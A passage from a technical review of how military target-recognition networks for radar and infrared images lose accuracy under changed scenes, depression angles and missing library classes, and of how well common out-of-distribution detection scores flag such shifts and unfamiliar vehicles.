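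Removing the background still recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. Even the vehicle-only network dropped from 94.7% to 30.8%. Some of that remaining loss may also come from the ground, because the "vehicle-only" images still included some of it. Each image was a square 80 pixels wide and the typical box around a vehicle was 45, so the box filled about a third of the square and the rest was mostly ground. The new scenes also change the vehicle's own signature, since buildings can put it in shadow and echoes from trees can cover it. Cropping the images more tightly therefore may not fix a large loss in a new scene.

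Shaya repeated the controls with SARATR-X, a foundation model, meaning a network first trained on a very large general collection and then adapted to a particular task. Its developers first trained it to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. In the standard tests on whole chips, it did about as well as ConvNeXt, scoring 99.1% on MSTAR and 91.3% on ATRNet-STAR. Given only the ground, it scored 79.2% and 67.5%, which is 6 and 4 points higher than ConvNeXt. On new scenes it scored only 16.8% with the whole chip and 26.1% with the vehicle alone.

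Shaya suggests that filling in missing parts of radar images teaches a network to model the texture of terrain, but he did not test this. His comparison covers one foundation model with one training recipe, and the recipe clearly affects the results. In the official tests, SARATR-X did better than ConvNeXt on new scenes (19.5% against 16.5%), but in his it did worse. On woodland, his ConvNeXt scored 20.0% and the official one 4.2%. In both sets of results, pretraining on radar images did not solve the problem of changed scenes.

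### Gaps in depression angle

The official test of depression angle uses only one training angle, 15°. To find out how accuracy depends on the gap between training and test angles, Shaya trained ConvNeXt on every combination of one, two or three of ATRNet-STAR's four angles and tested it on the angles left out. He gave each network 230 images per class, however many angles they came from. Otherwise, a network trained at three angles would also have had three times as many images as one trained at a single angle, and either difference could have explained an improvement in accuracy.

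Averaged over all the combinations, accuracy was about 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. The results for networks trained at a single angle show how much accuracy varied around these averages. The figures on the diagonal are for images taken at the training angle but not used in training.

| Trained at | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
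|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 88.0% | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | 87.8% | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | 89.2% | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | 82.8% |

Shaya puts the loss at 15 to 20 points for every 15° of gap. In this table the first 15° brings a larger drop of 29 points, from an average of 87% at the training angle to 58% one step away. Accuracy then falls by about 19 and 13 points over the next two steps. The 87% may be too high, since those images were close neighbours of the training images. ATRNet-STAR has no angles between its 15° steps, so it cannot show whether accuracy falls gradually over the first few degrees or all at once.

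Accuracy depends on the angles themselves as well as the size of the gap between them. The network trained at 45° scored 72% when tested at 30° but only 42% at 60°, though both gaps are 15°. It scored higher, 47%, at 15°, where the gap is 30°. A test engineer who has measured the loss across a 15° gap in the middle of the range therefore can't assume the same loss at the steep end.

Shaya's possible explanation is that shadows, layover and the main reflections all change fastest at steep angles, but he did not test this. Simple geometry supports this for layover but not for shadows. On flat ground, the shadow of a 2 m vehicle shortens by 4 m between 15° and 30°, but by less than 1 m between 45° and 60°. The layover shift equals the vehicle's height times the tangent of the depression angle, so it grows by 0.6 m between 15° and 30° and by 1.5 m between 45° and 60°.

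Adding training angles did not help when the total number of training images was fixed. For a test at 45°, training at 30° alone gave 71.0%, and splitting the images between 30° and 60° gave 71.3%. Splitting them between 15° and 30° gave 63.9%, because half the images then came from a less useful angle. A real collection programme would normally gain images with each extra flight, so this result applies to dividing a fixed number of images and is not a reason to avoid collecting at more angles.

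Training on more images from one angle seems to help only when the test angle is not too far from it. The official ConvNeXt trained on 24,361 images at 15°, more than two and a half times as many as Shaya's. It did better at 30° (63.2% against 54.6%) and at 45° (45.1% against 41.0%), but not at 60° (21.3% against 22.4%). The training recipes also differed, so the comparison is rough.

### The partial-library effect

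The angle tests above left out an entire angle for every class. Real libraries usually have images of most vehicles at a given angle and lack them for a few. Shaya reproduced this situation in the 30-vehicle experiment mentioned earlier, which went as follows:

1. He chose a first angle, such as 15°, and a second, such as 60°.
2. He divided the 40 vehicle types into four groups of ten and picked one group to be missing at the second angle.
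3. The network received 230 images of each missing vehicle, all at the first angle. It received the same number of each of the other 30 vehicles, half at the first angle and half at the second.
4. He tested the network on all 40 vehicles at the second angle.
5. He repeated the experiment until every group had been the missing one, then combined the results.

All 40 vehicles are library classes, since the network trained on each of them. But ten have no images at the test angle.

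| Angles | Missing vehicles, if no vehicle has images at the test angle | Missing vehicles, if the other 30 do | The other 30 | Missing vehicles given one of the 30 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° to 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° to 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° to 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

With a 45° gap, adding 60° training images of 30 vehicles cut the network's accuracy on the ten vehicles without such images from 22.4% to 9.0%, even though those ten had the same number of training images in both cases. This is probably because every 60° training image was labeled as one of the 30 vehicles, so the network could reduce its training errors by learning that a steep view always means one of those 30. It would then have wrongly applied this rule to the other ten. When no vehicle had training images at 60°, the network could not learn the rule.

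The pattern of errors supports this. The network misnamed 91% of the missing vehicles' images, and in nearly all of those errors (89.5 of the 91 points) it chose one of the 30 vehicles. Random guessing would have put only about three quarters of the errors there, because the 30 make up three quarters of the list. The effect was small for a 15° gap, which suggests that the rule does most harm where the network has little other information to use.

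Overall accuracy can rise even when accuracy on some vehicles falls. In a test at 60° with equal numbers of all 40 vehicles, the network would score about 22% if it had no training images at that angle. With images of 30 vehicles at that angle, it would score about 54%, even though its accuracy on the other ten would more than halve. Only a separate figure for each class would show that loss. The loss also varied with the choice of missing vehicles, and in the worst group accuracy fell to 2.7%. The experiment covers only three pairs of angles and one way of grouping the vehicles, so the exact figures may not carry over to another library.

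To an operator, the result looks the same as a misnamed new class, but the cause and remedy are different. A developer can find this gap by counting the images of each class at each angle. Shaya proposes sending an image to an analyst when the gap for a candidate class is large.

### Infrared and visible-light images

Infrared and visible-light recognisers face many of the same changes as radar recognisers, and some that affect radar less. An infrared camera records heat, so a tank with a warm engine may stand out against cold ground at night and fade into the background on a hot afternoon. *YOLOatr* (2025), a study of target recognition in thermal video, lists weather, time of day, sensor calibration and viewpoint among the things that change a target's appearance. Distance also changes it, because military sensors view targets from a wide range of distances and from much farther away than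 most cameras do. *YOLOatr* attributes the lack of large labelled infrared datasets of military objects to confidentiality. Without such datasets, it is difficult for outsiders to run controlled tests like those on radar images.

Infrared drone images of ordinary vehicles are easier to find in public datasets. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes large differences within and between these datasets, caused by changes in place, time of day, altitude, weather and sensor. One of them, RTDOD, introduces new weather and lighting in stages, which is closer to changing one condition at a time.

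Ratches (2011), in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, judged that the performance then available fell far short of what the armed services required, largely because targets were so hard to find in realistic surroundings. The review predates the neural networks in use today.

### Reports from military use

Public accounts of military systems describe drops in performance as large as those in the radar experiments. In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported on an experimental US Air Force recogniser. Its developers had trained it on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then gave it data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said the recogniser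 was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although it was confident that it was right 90% of the time.

Unlike Shaya's published results, this report includes a confidence figure, 90%. If that figure is accurate, rejecting answers with low confidence would have stopped few of the errors. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test can't show which change caused the errors. It is also unclear whether 90% was the recogniser's average confidence or the share of answers it gave with high confidence.

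The best-known reports concern Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video and later extended to satellite images and other data. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which the software picked out a disused tank in satellite pictures and asked soldiers to confirm it. According to Bloomberg figures from early 2024, repeated in The Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, but Maven's rate fell to 30% in snow.

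Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on the project, told The Wire China that algorithms which had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, puts the earlier success rate in Afghanistan at 70%. In Ukraine, Manson said, the algorithms failed to recognise tanks, objects in snow, or the difference between a working tank and one whose turret had been blown off.

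These accounts fit the general warning in the Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026) that such algorithms are reliable only where conditions match their training. They are weak measurements because they come from journalists and an officer's remarks, without the test images or the scoring method. "Accuracy" could mean the share of tanks the software found or the share of its detections that were right, and these can differ greatly. The figures also describe earlier versions of the software, so they are not a guide to how Maven performs now.

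The reports also mix changed conditions with new classes. Manson said that both the objects and the background were different in the Philippines. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she said that in early 2022 the software was not adapted "to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks". If a version of the software had no tank class, its failure to name a tank does not measure the effect of snow. The Bloomberg figures come closest to isolating a condition, because they compare tanks in snow with tanks in general, but the snowy images may have differed in other ways.

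Later events in Ukraine suggest that such losses can be reversed. The Americans collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had their contractors retrain the algorithms. Detection scores that had dropped to between 10% and 30% began to recover, Manson told The Wire China. In the podcast she said some of the retraining happened overnight, but in the interview she stressed that the recovery took time. More images have not always been enough. From 2023 the US military gathered many pictures of Chinese vessels, and its software learned to recognise a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration, but accuracy at sea remained lower than anyone wanted. On a drone boat with a single camera, a drop of spray on the lens could interrupt tracking.

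## Which detection scores respond to which kind of change

A detection score that fell along with accuracy in snow or at a steep angle could warn an operator not to trust the recogniser's answer. But the score may also fall for images that the recogniser identifies correctly, and a low value doesn't show whether the vehicle is missing from the library or only looks different. A score's behaviour depends on which of the network's internal numbers it uses. The large comparisons of scores use photographs, mostly with networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so they can help radar testers decide what to check but can't replace those checks.

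### Six common scores

A neural network first turns an image into a long list of numbers called features, then uses them to compute a raw score, or logit, for each library class. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) describes the main detection scores built from features and logits. In the table, z_c is the logit for class c and h is the list of features.

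| Score | Formula | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | max_c exp(z_c) / Σ_c exp(z_c) | One class is well ahead of the rest |
| Maximum logit | max_c z_c | The top class has a high raw score |
| Energy | log Σ_c exp(z_c) | One or more classes have high raw scores |
| Mahalanobis distance | −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c) | The features are near a class average |
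| k-nearest-neighbour distance | −‖h − n‖ | The features are near those of k training images |
| ViM (virtual-logit matching) | log Σ_c exp(z_c) − α‖r‖ | Raw scores are high and the features vary in the usual ways |

**Softmax, maximum logit and energy** use only the raw scores. Softmax gives the leading class 84% both for raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 and for the much weaker scores of 1, −1 and −2. Between the first set and the second, the maximum logit falls from 4 to 1 and the energy from 4.17 to 1.17, so either could reveal a poor match, such as a truck outside the listed classes.

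The same property makes the other two scores sensitive to changed conditions. Noise or low contrast can weaken the features of a listed tank until its raw scores are also 1, −1 and −2. The recogniser still names the tank correctly and the softmax share is still 84%, but the other two scores drop as far as they did for the truck. Changed conditions can also lower the softmax share, which would fall to 63% if noise halved the original raw scores to 2, 1 and 0.5.

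**Mahalanobis distance** measures how far the features lie from the nearest class average μ_c, in units of their normal spread, which the matrix S records. Suppose a network has two unrelated features. Among training images of one class, the first typically varies by 3 and the second by 0.5. A shift of 1.5 in the first feature adds (1.5/3)² = 0.25 to the squared distance, while the same shift in the second adds (1.5/0.5)² = 9. If the first feature follows brightness and the second follows sharpness, a slightly blurred tank could have a far larger distance than a much darker one.

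**k-nearest-neighbour distance.** Here n is the features of the k-th closest training image, with k chosen by the developer. The score requires no assumption about how each class's features are distributed. Zooming in on a vehicle can move its features to a region with few training images, which lowers the score even if the correct class keeps the highest raw score.

**ViM** finds the main directions in which the training features vary and measures the part of a new image's features that lies outside them, called the residual. The score is the energy minus the residual's length times a constant α. With an energy of 4.17, α = 1 and a residual length of 1, the score is 3.17. If noise increases the length to 3 and the energy stays the same, the score drops to 1.17. The raw scores may hardly change, because they may depend very little on the directions that the noise affects.

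Some newer methods edit the features before computing the energy. ReAct caps unusually large features, and ASH removes most of the small ones. None of these scores can detect a new class whose features match those of a listed class.

### The ImageNet-OOD experiments

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to test new classes with as little change of appearance as possible. Its 31,807 photographs of 637 classes come from the same larger collection as the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the new and listed classes were collected by the same process. They left out all plants and animals because the category names were inconsistent. For instance, "herbivore" included pictures of cattle, a listed class, although the official hierarchy didn't connect the two. After choosing the classes, they spent another six hours removing photographs that might have been mislabeled.

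They computed nine scores on 13 convolutional networks, a common type of image network, and the table gives the average AUROCs. In the first two columns of figures, the familiar images are ordinary ImageNet photographs. The new classes in the first column come from OpenImage-O, an earlier test set gathered from a different source, and those in the second come from ImageNet-OOD. In the last three columns, the familiar images show listed classes in changed conditions, and the new classes are again from ImageNet-OOD. The "corrupted" images have defects such as blur and noise, and the "renditions" include cartoons, toys and origami.

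| Score | Ordinary vs OpenImage-O | Ordinary vs ImageNet-OOD | Corrupted vs ImageNet-OOD | Renditions vs ImageNet-OOD | Sketches vs ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 84.6% | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 52.3% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 43.6% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
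| k-nearest neighbour | 76.0% | 59.3% | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 55.4% | 36.3% | 38.0% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 51.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 41.4% | 35.0% | 36.9% |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beat the softmax baseline by 5.5 points and ViM beat it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, neither beat the baseline, and the best newer score, Max-Cosine, gained only 0.9 points. Yang and colleagues examined the pictures on which the newer scores and the baseline disagreed most, and found that ViM tended to give low scores to pictures that resembled plain textures, and ASH-B to pictures containing text. They found more texture-like pictures from a different visual domain in OpenImage-O, so part of the newer scores' advantage there probably came from differences in appearance.

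When the images of listed classes were renditions, every detection score fell below 50%, meaning it tended to rank photographs of new classes as more familiar than those renditions. The softmax baseline did best, at 48.0%, compared with 35.9% for ViM.

Yang and colleagues checked whether renditions were easier to detect only because they differed more from the training photographs than new classes did. They used a separate network to measure each image's distance from its nearest training photograph, then compared groups of renditions and new classes at similar distances. Energy, ViM and ReAct still detected the renditions more easily. For energy, the fitted line for renditions started about 9.5 points of AUROC higher than the line for new classes. The baseline showed no statistically clear difference.

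Yang and colleagues set each score's threshold to reject 75% of the new-class images, then counted how many correct answers about listed classes the same threshold would reject.

| Score | Correct answers lost: ordinary photographs | Renditions | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 18.0% | 41.9% | 53.6% |
| Maximum logit | 17.8% | 58.7% | 65.6% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 61.2% | 67.4% |
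| ViM | 22.2% | 68.8% | 85.3% |
| k-nearest neighbour | 57.8% | 83.1% | 92.3% |

On ordinary photographs, ViM discards only slightly more correct answers than the baseline does. On corrupted photographs, it discards 85% of correct answers, compared with 54% for the baseline. A test engineer who compared the two only in clear conditions would miss most of this difference.

### A zoomed ostrich and untrained networks

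Yang and colleagues illustrated the effect of zoom with a photograph of an ostrich, a listed class. Before the zoom, the softmax probability was close to 100%, and every score they compared ranked the picture above at least 99% of the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD. After they zoomed in, the network still classified the ostrich correctly with 98% confidence, and the softmax score still ranked it above 95.3% of the new-class images. The energy score ranked it above only 83.7%, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%. This single picture shows that a small change can move these scores, but not how often that happens.

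They also computed seven scores on untrained networks with random weights. Such a network has no familiar classes, so a sound detection score should have an AUROC near 50% on any test set. The AUROC stayed near 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but badly blurred photographs scored as unfamiliar and noisy ones as more familiar than clean ones. This is probably because random weights produce larger features when an image contains more fine contrast, which noise adds and blur removes. Whatever the reason, part of the change in a score under blur or noise can occur without the network having learned what is familiar. The result held for two other network designs, except for ViM on one of them.

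### Why the softmax baseline wins at failure detection

The aim of failure detection is to flag every wrong answer, whatever its cause. Objects from new classes count as failures, as do objects from known classes that the network misnames. A correctly named object counts as a success even in changed conditions. By this standard, the baseline beat all eight newer scores on every test Yang and colleagues ran. With ordinary photographs and ImageNet-OOD, its AUROC was 86.9%, against 84.1% for the maximum logit and 82.5% for ViM. When renditions replaced the ordinary photographs, the figures fell to 76.1%, 68.9% and 67.1%.

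The maximum logit is slightly better at detecting new classes but worse at detecting failures. Splitting the listed photographs into those the network named correctly and those it got wrong shows why. Each figure below is the probability that the first kind of image scores above the second.

| Comparison | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly named listed object above new class | 86.9% | 86.3% | 85.4% |
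| Misnamed listed object above new class | 54.7% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| Correctly named listed object above misnamed one | 86.4% | 77.7% | 76.2% |

The newer scores are no better at separating correct answers from new classes. They give higher scores to listed objects that the network misnamed, which raises the AUROC on a new-class test because those objects belong to listed classes. For a network that names 76% of the listed photographs correctly, the overall AUROC is 0.76 × 86.9 + 0.24 × 54.7 = 79.2% for the baseline and, by the same calculation, 80.4% for the maximum logit. The improvement of about one point comes entirely from wrong answers, which the operator would want the system to reject.

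Suppose one tank clearly matches a single library class, with raw scores of 4, 2 and 1, while another resembles two classes, with raw scores of 4, 3.8 and 1. The second tank's top softmax share is only 54%, which reflects the close contest. The maximum logit is 4 for both tanks. The energy rises from 4.17 for the first tank to 4.62 for the second, because the second class adds more to the sum. Energy therefore ranks a likely confusion between two listed tanks as more familiar than a clear identification.

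### How the look of an unfamiliar mark affects detection

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an unfamiliar mark can be easier to detect when it resembles what the network is trained to find. The name comes from an experiment in which people counting passes between players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. The study covers 40 detection methods with 3,795 combinations of settings, three network designs and seven tests.

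In the main tests, networks classified skin lesions as malignant or benign. The training pictures contained no ink marks or colour charts, which doctors sometimes leave in the frame. Anthony and colleagues tested detection on pictures with these marks or charts, sorted by whether their colour was close to that of a lesion. The lesions were still the same kind of object, so this was a changed condition, not a new class.

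Most methods detected lesion-coloured marks better than marks of other colours. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. The k-nearest-neighbour score reached 85.6% on red ink but 70.1% on green, purple and black ink. Methods based on features lost an average of 7.1 points across the two sets of real marks when the colour was unlike a lesion, while methods based mainly on the network's final outputs lost 1.5. Only one of the 40 methods showed no loss in any of the three skin tests. It rebuilds each picture with a generative model and measures the error.

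Because red and black marks might also have differed in some other way, such as size or position, Anthony and colleagues digitally recoloured the charts, turning lesion-coloured ones black and others the average colour of a lesion. Most methods again detected the lesion-coloured versions better. In a chest X-ray experiment, the researchers trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears bright, and then added small squares of different brightness to the test images. The Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, the score detected dark squares better. The effects were modest, at about 6 and 4 points, but the reversal is good evidence that the target's appearance influences which marks a detector finds.

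The study also partly explains why feature-based methods lost more. The colour of a mark tended to affect features that already varied a lot in training (a moderate correlation of 0.47), and the Mahalanobis formula discounts such variation. Removing the five directions most closely related to colour narrowed the gap for several feature-based methods. Training with random colour changes helped some methods and hurt others.

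Marks that are hard to detect can still cause errors. Purple ink lowered the network's accuracy by about 20 points and black ink by about 9. The tests on factory products showed the same pattern. On metal nuts, the k-nearest-neighbour AUROC fell from 71.0% for similar ink to 36.9% for dissimilar ink, although that test had only 16 pictures with ink.

It is uncertain whether the effect carries over to radar. If it does, a detector on a network that relies on bright reflections might flag an extra bright spot more readily than an odd dark patch. Testers could check this by adding bright and dark patches of equal size to chips of listed vehicles, much as in the X-ray experiment.

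### Newer benchmarks

Two 2026 benchmarks tested many scores on the same network design and the same five sets of new classes. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) counted inputs with changed conditions as ones to detect, whereas Guglielmo and Masana counted them as familiar. The figures in the table are AUROCs. The second column of figures comes from Guglielmo and Masana, and the rest come from Mondal and colleagues.

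| Score | New classes vs ordinary photographs | New classes, with changed conditions counted as familiar | Detecting corrupted photographs | Detecting renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 81.6% | 67.7% | 78.5% | 80.5% |
| Maximum logit | 84.3% | 67.3% | 82.4% | 86.7% |
| Energy | 84.0% | 66.7% | 82.5% | 87.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 66.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% | 69.8% |
| k-nearest neighbour | 82.6% | 66.3% | 85.0% | 87.6% |
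| ViM | 84.4% | 69.1% | 84.9% | 87.9% |
| ASH | 88.7% | 76.3% | 83.9% | 85.2% |

Counting changed conditions as familiar lowers every score in the table by 8 to 17 points. The last two columns help explain why. Energy, ViM and k-nearest neighbour separate renditions of listed classes from ordinary photographs at least as well as they separate new classes, so a low value from any of them could mean either a new class or a changed condition.

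ASH clearly leads in the second column, but its advantage depends on the test set. On SSB-Hard, whose new classes are close to the listed ones, ASH scored 54.7%, the softmax baseline 56.7% and ViM 45.9%. GradNorm, which needs an extra backward pass through the network, did best there with 61.3%. On pictures of textures, ViM scored 93.1%, ASH 89.5% and the baseline 69.3%. Averaging these sets hides that the newer scores do best when the new classes also look different. GradNorm's lead isn't reliable either, since it did worse than the baseline on ImageNet-OOD.

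Small changes in conditions are hard for any of these scores to detect. Mondal and colleagues tested ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs of the listed classes, and none of their 21 scores exceeded 58.8% on it. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* likewise reports AUROCs between 54% and 59% for most methods on ImageNet-V2 and on a set of generated images, with better results for larger changes. Scores should ignore harmless changes, and these figures don't show whether the missed changes did any harm.

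Mondal and colleagues also averaged the detection results over eight kinds of change, including deliberate attacks on the network and generated pictures. A variant of the softmax score that first divides the raw scores by a constant had the highest average, 71.7%. The ordinary softmax score ranked tenth with 68.0%. Much of this difference comes from one set of generated pictures, on which the variant scored 61.6% and the ordinary version 41.4%, so the ranking is weak evidence of which scores best detect changes in weather or viewing angle.

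*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a harder test, in which all the familiar images show changed conditions and the unfamiliar ones differ only in class. Energy scored 59.4%, the maximum logit 61.3% and ViM 64.7%. The paper's own method, which checks how the components of an object fit together and so depends less on style, reached about 80%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it still accepted 56% to 58% of the new-class images. ViM did better than the maximum logit here but worse in the ImageNet-OOD tests with renditions and sketches, another sign that rankings don't transfer well between tests.

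The best score also depends on the type of network. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on convolutional networks and on vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. On convolutional networks, energy and the maximum logit were strongest for new image sets close to the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the distance grew. On the transformers, scores similar to ViM's residual did well. Simple probability scores were best on both types of network for finding misnamed objects from listed classes. The study groups test sets by distance and doesn't separate changed conditions from new classes, so it can't show which of the two caused a score to fall.

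The ranking on standard new-class tests has changed since ImageNet-OOD, and methods such as ASH now outperform the softmax baseline by a wide margin on average. The evidence for replacing the baseline is weaker when the new classes look like the known ones, or when the aim is to catch wrong answers.

### A density model for changed conditions

Another approach models the images directly, without a classifier. Viviers and colleagues based their CovariateFlow detector on their frequency-based definition of covariate shift. It learns what fine detail normally accompanies a given blurred image. The model is a normalising flow, a network that uses reversible steps to convert its input into numbers that follow a simple probability distribution, so it can calculate an exact probability density for each image. Training requires only ordinary images, without class labels or examples of corruption.

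The obvious score is the logarithm of this density, the log-likelihood. A low value marks a picture as unfamiliar. The score detects added noise well but fails on blur and colour changes, because the model assigns a high density to pictures with little fine detail. On corrupted versions of photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, its average AUROC was only 25.5%, well below the 50% expected by chance.

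Viviers and colleagues added a second quantity, which measures how steeply the log-likelihood changes when the pixels change slightly. It misses noise but responds to blur and colour. They combined the two as follows:

D(x) = |L(x) − μ_L| / σ_L + |T(x) − μ_T| / σ_T

L is the log-likelihood, T is the steepness, and their averages μ and standard deviations σ come from the training pictures. Unlike with the scores above, a large D means the picture is unfamiliar. Suppose a blurred picture has a log-likelihood three standard deviations above average and a steepness one standard deviation below. Based on log-likelihood alone, it would seem very familiar, but D is 3 + 1 = 4 because it counts deviations in both directions.

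The combination raised the average AUROC to 72.3% on the 200 classes and to 74.9% on a set of tiny pictures from ten classes. On the 200 classes, AUROC rose from 64% under the mildest corruption to 80% under the most severe. Mondal and colleagues report higher figures for several ordinary classifier scores on corrupted photographs, but the two sets of results aren't directly comparable because the picture sizes and class lists differ.

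CovariateFlow's score doesn't depend on which class the recogniser chooses. This is its main advantage, but it also means the score can't show whether the recogniser's answer is still right. Because CovariateFlow focuses on fine detail, it would probably detect radar receiver noise or poor focus better than a new depression angle, which also changes the target's outline and shadow.

### Score families and the two kinds of shift

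The table summarizes these results. An asterisk marks findings that the studies described here obtained only on photographs. The one radar entry refers to Inkawhich's test with handwritten digits.

| Score family | Response to a new class | Response to a changed condition |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | About as good as newer scores when appearance barely changes*; failed on digits in one small radar test | Least affected by renditions and sketches*, but still discards many correct answers* |
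| Maximum logit and energy | Little or no gain over softmax on ImageNet-OOD* | Fall more than softmax for renditions and corruption* |
| Mahalanobis and k-nearest neighbour | Weak on ImageNet-OOD*; k-nearest neighbour does better when new classes also look different* | Reject most correct answers under corruption*; reaction depends on the colour or brightness of the change (photographs and X-rays) |
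| ViM | Equal to softmax on ImageNet-OOD*; very good on textures* | Falls sharply for renditions, corruption and, in one example, zoom* |
| Edited features (ASH, ReAct) | ASH leads on average in newer tests*, but not on close classes* | ASH is less affected by renditions than most*; ReAct is strongly affected* |
| Density model (CovariateFlow) | Not designed for this | Detects noise, blur and colour changes moderately well*, without showing whether the answer is right |

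## Detecting new classes that resemble known ones

An armoured carrier missing from the library can have the same size, outline and brightest reflections as one in it. Detectors miss new classes that resemble known ones far more often than they miss noise or obviously different objects. The ASH score, for instance, did well on pictures of textures but little better than chance on photographs of new classes similar to the known ones.

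### Features that leave out the difference

A classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. Suppose a recogniser is trained on two classes, tanks and trucks, and the reflection from the turret is enough to tell them apart. Training then does little to make it measure anything else, such as barrel length or the shape of the rear hull. A self-propelled gun, which is not one of the training classes, also has a turret, so it may produce the same features as a tank. If it does, the common detection scores cannot distinguish the two.

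Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with small photographs in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', because the training task had not required the network to learn what separates a dog from a cat. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

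A network can also treat an object as "near" a known class when no person would. In another experiment, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled many dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. A tester therefore can't rely on comparing vehicles by eye to predict which unlisted ones a recogniser will mistake for known ones.

*Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) describes the same problem in terms of which features an image activates. An object very different from the classes in the library activates fewer of the features associated with any one class, so its overall pattern looks weak or odd. An object from a new class that resembles a known one activates much the same features as a real member of the known class, so scores that summarise the whole pattern differ little between the two.

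### How much the features can reveal

Li and colleagues tried to measure how much of the problem lies in the features and how much in the scores. Using features from four networks trained on ImageNet, they trained a simple linear classifier to separate photographs of listed classes from photographs of new ones. The classifier learned from labeled examples of both, which a real detector never has. It still made errors on held-out photographs, especially on ImageNet-OOD, the test set that keeps changes of appearance small.

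They call these errors irreducible, arguing that no score based on the same features could avoid them. That is a little too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary between the two groups, and a curved boundary might separate some images that a flat one cannot. The result is better read as an estimate of how many errors are unavoidable.

The Mahalanobis score can also miss a new object when the features do contain the difference, because it adds up deviations over all features, most of which have nothing to do with what makes the object new. In a hypothetical case with 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance of a familiar image averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. A new object that differs by 4 in one feature raises the average to 116, which is hard to notice. If the score used only that feature, familiar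 images would average 1 and the new object 17.

When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in the features, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But finding those directions required the new-class images, and the choice did not transfer to other datasets. With one network, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. A developer therefore can't choose the directions this way without knowing which new vehicles will appear.

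Detection scores computed from the raw scores have a further weakness, because they measure uncertainty about which listed class is right. An ordinary photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, all listed classes, so the network spreads its confidence over them. Li and colleagues found an AUROC of only about 60% when they compared such photographs with ImageNet-OOD. Conversely, networks often gave high confidence to pictures of stripes, which belong to no listed class. As with the desk, a radar recogniser that splits its confidence between the T-62 and T-72 tanks shows only that two vehicles in its library look alike.

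Larger networks reduce these errors but do not eliminate them. On ImageNet-OOD, at the threshold that keeps 95% of photographs from listed classes, the softmax score accepted 77% of new-class photographs with ResNet-50, a standard network. With the largest network tested, which was pretrained on a huge collection of internet images, the softmax score accepted 56% and the maximum logit accepted 45%. Even with that network, the linear classifier given the true answers fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC.

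### Errors in the tests themselves

Some apparent failures come from errors in the test set. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examined a benchmark for new classes that resemble known ones and found that its "new" images included a class the network had been trained on. The detector correctly scored those images as familiar, but the benchmark counted this as a mistake. Fixing the benchmark raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

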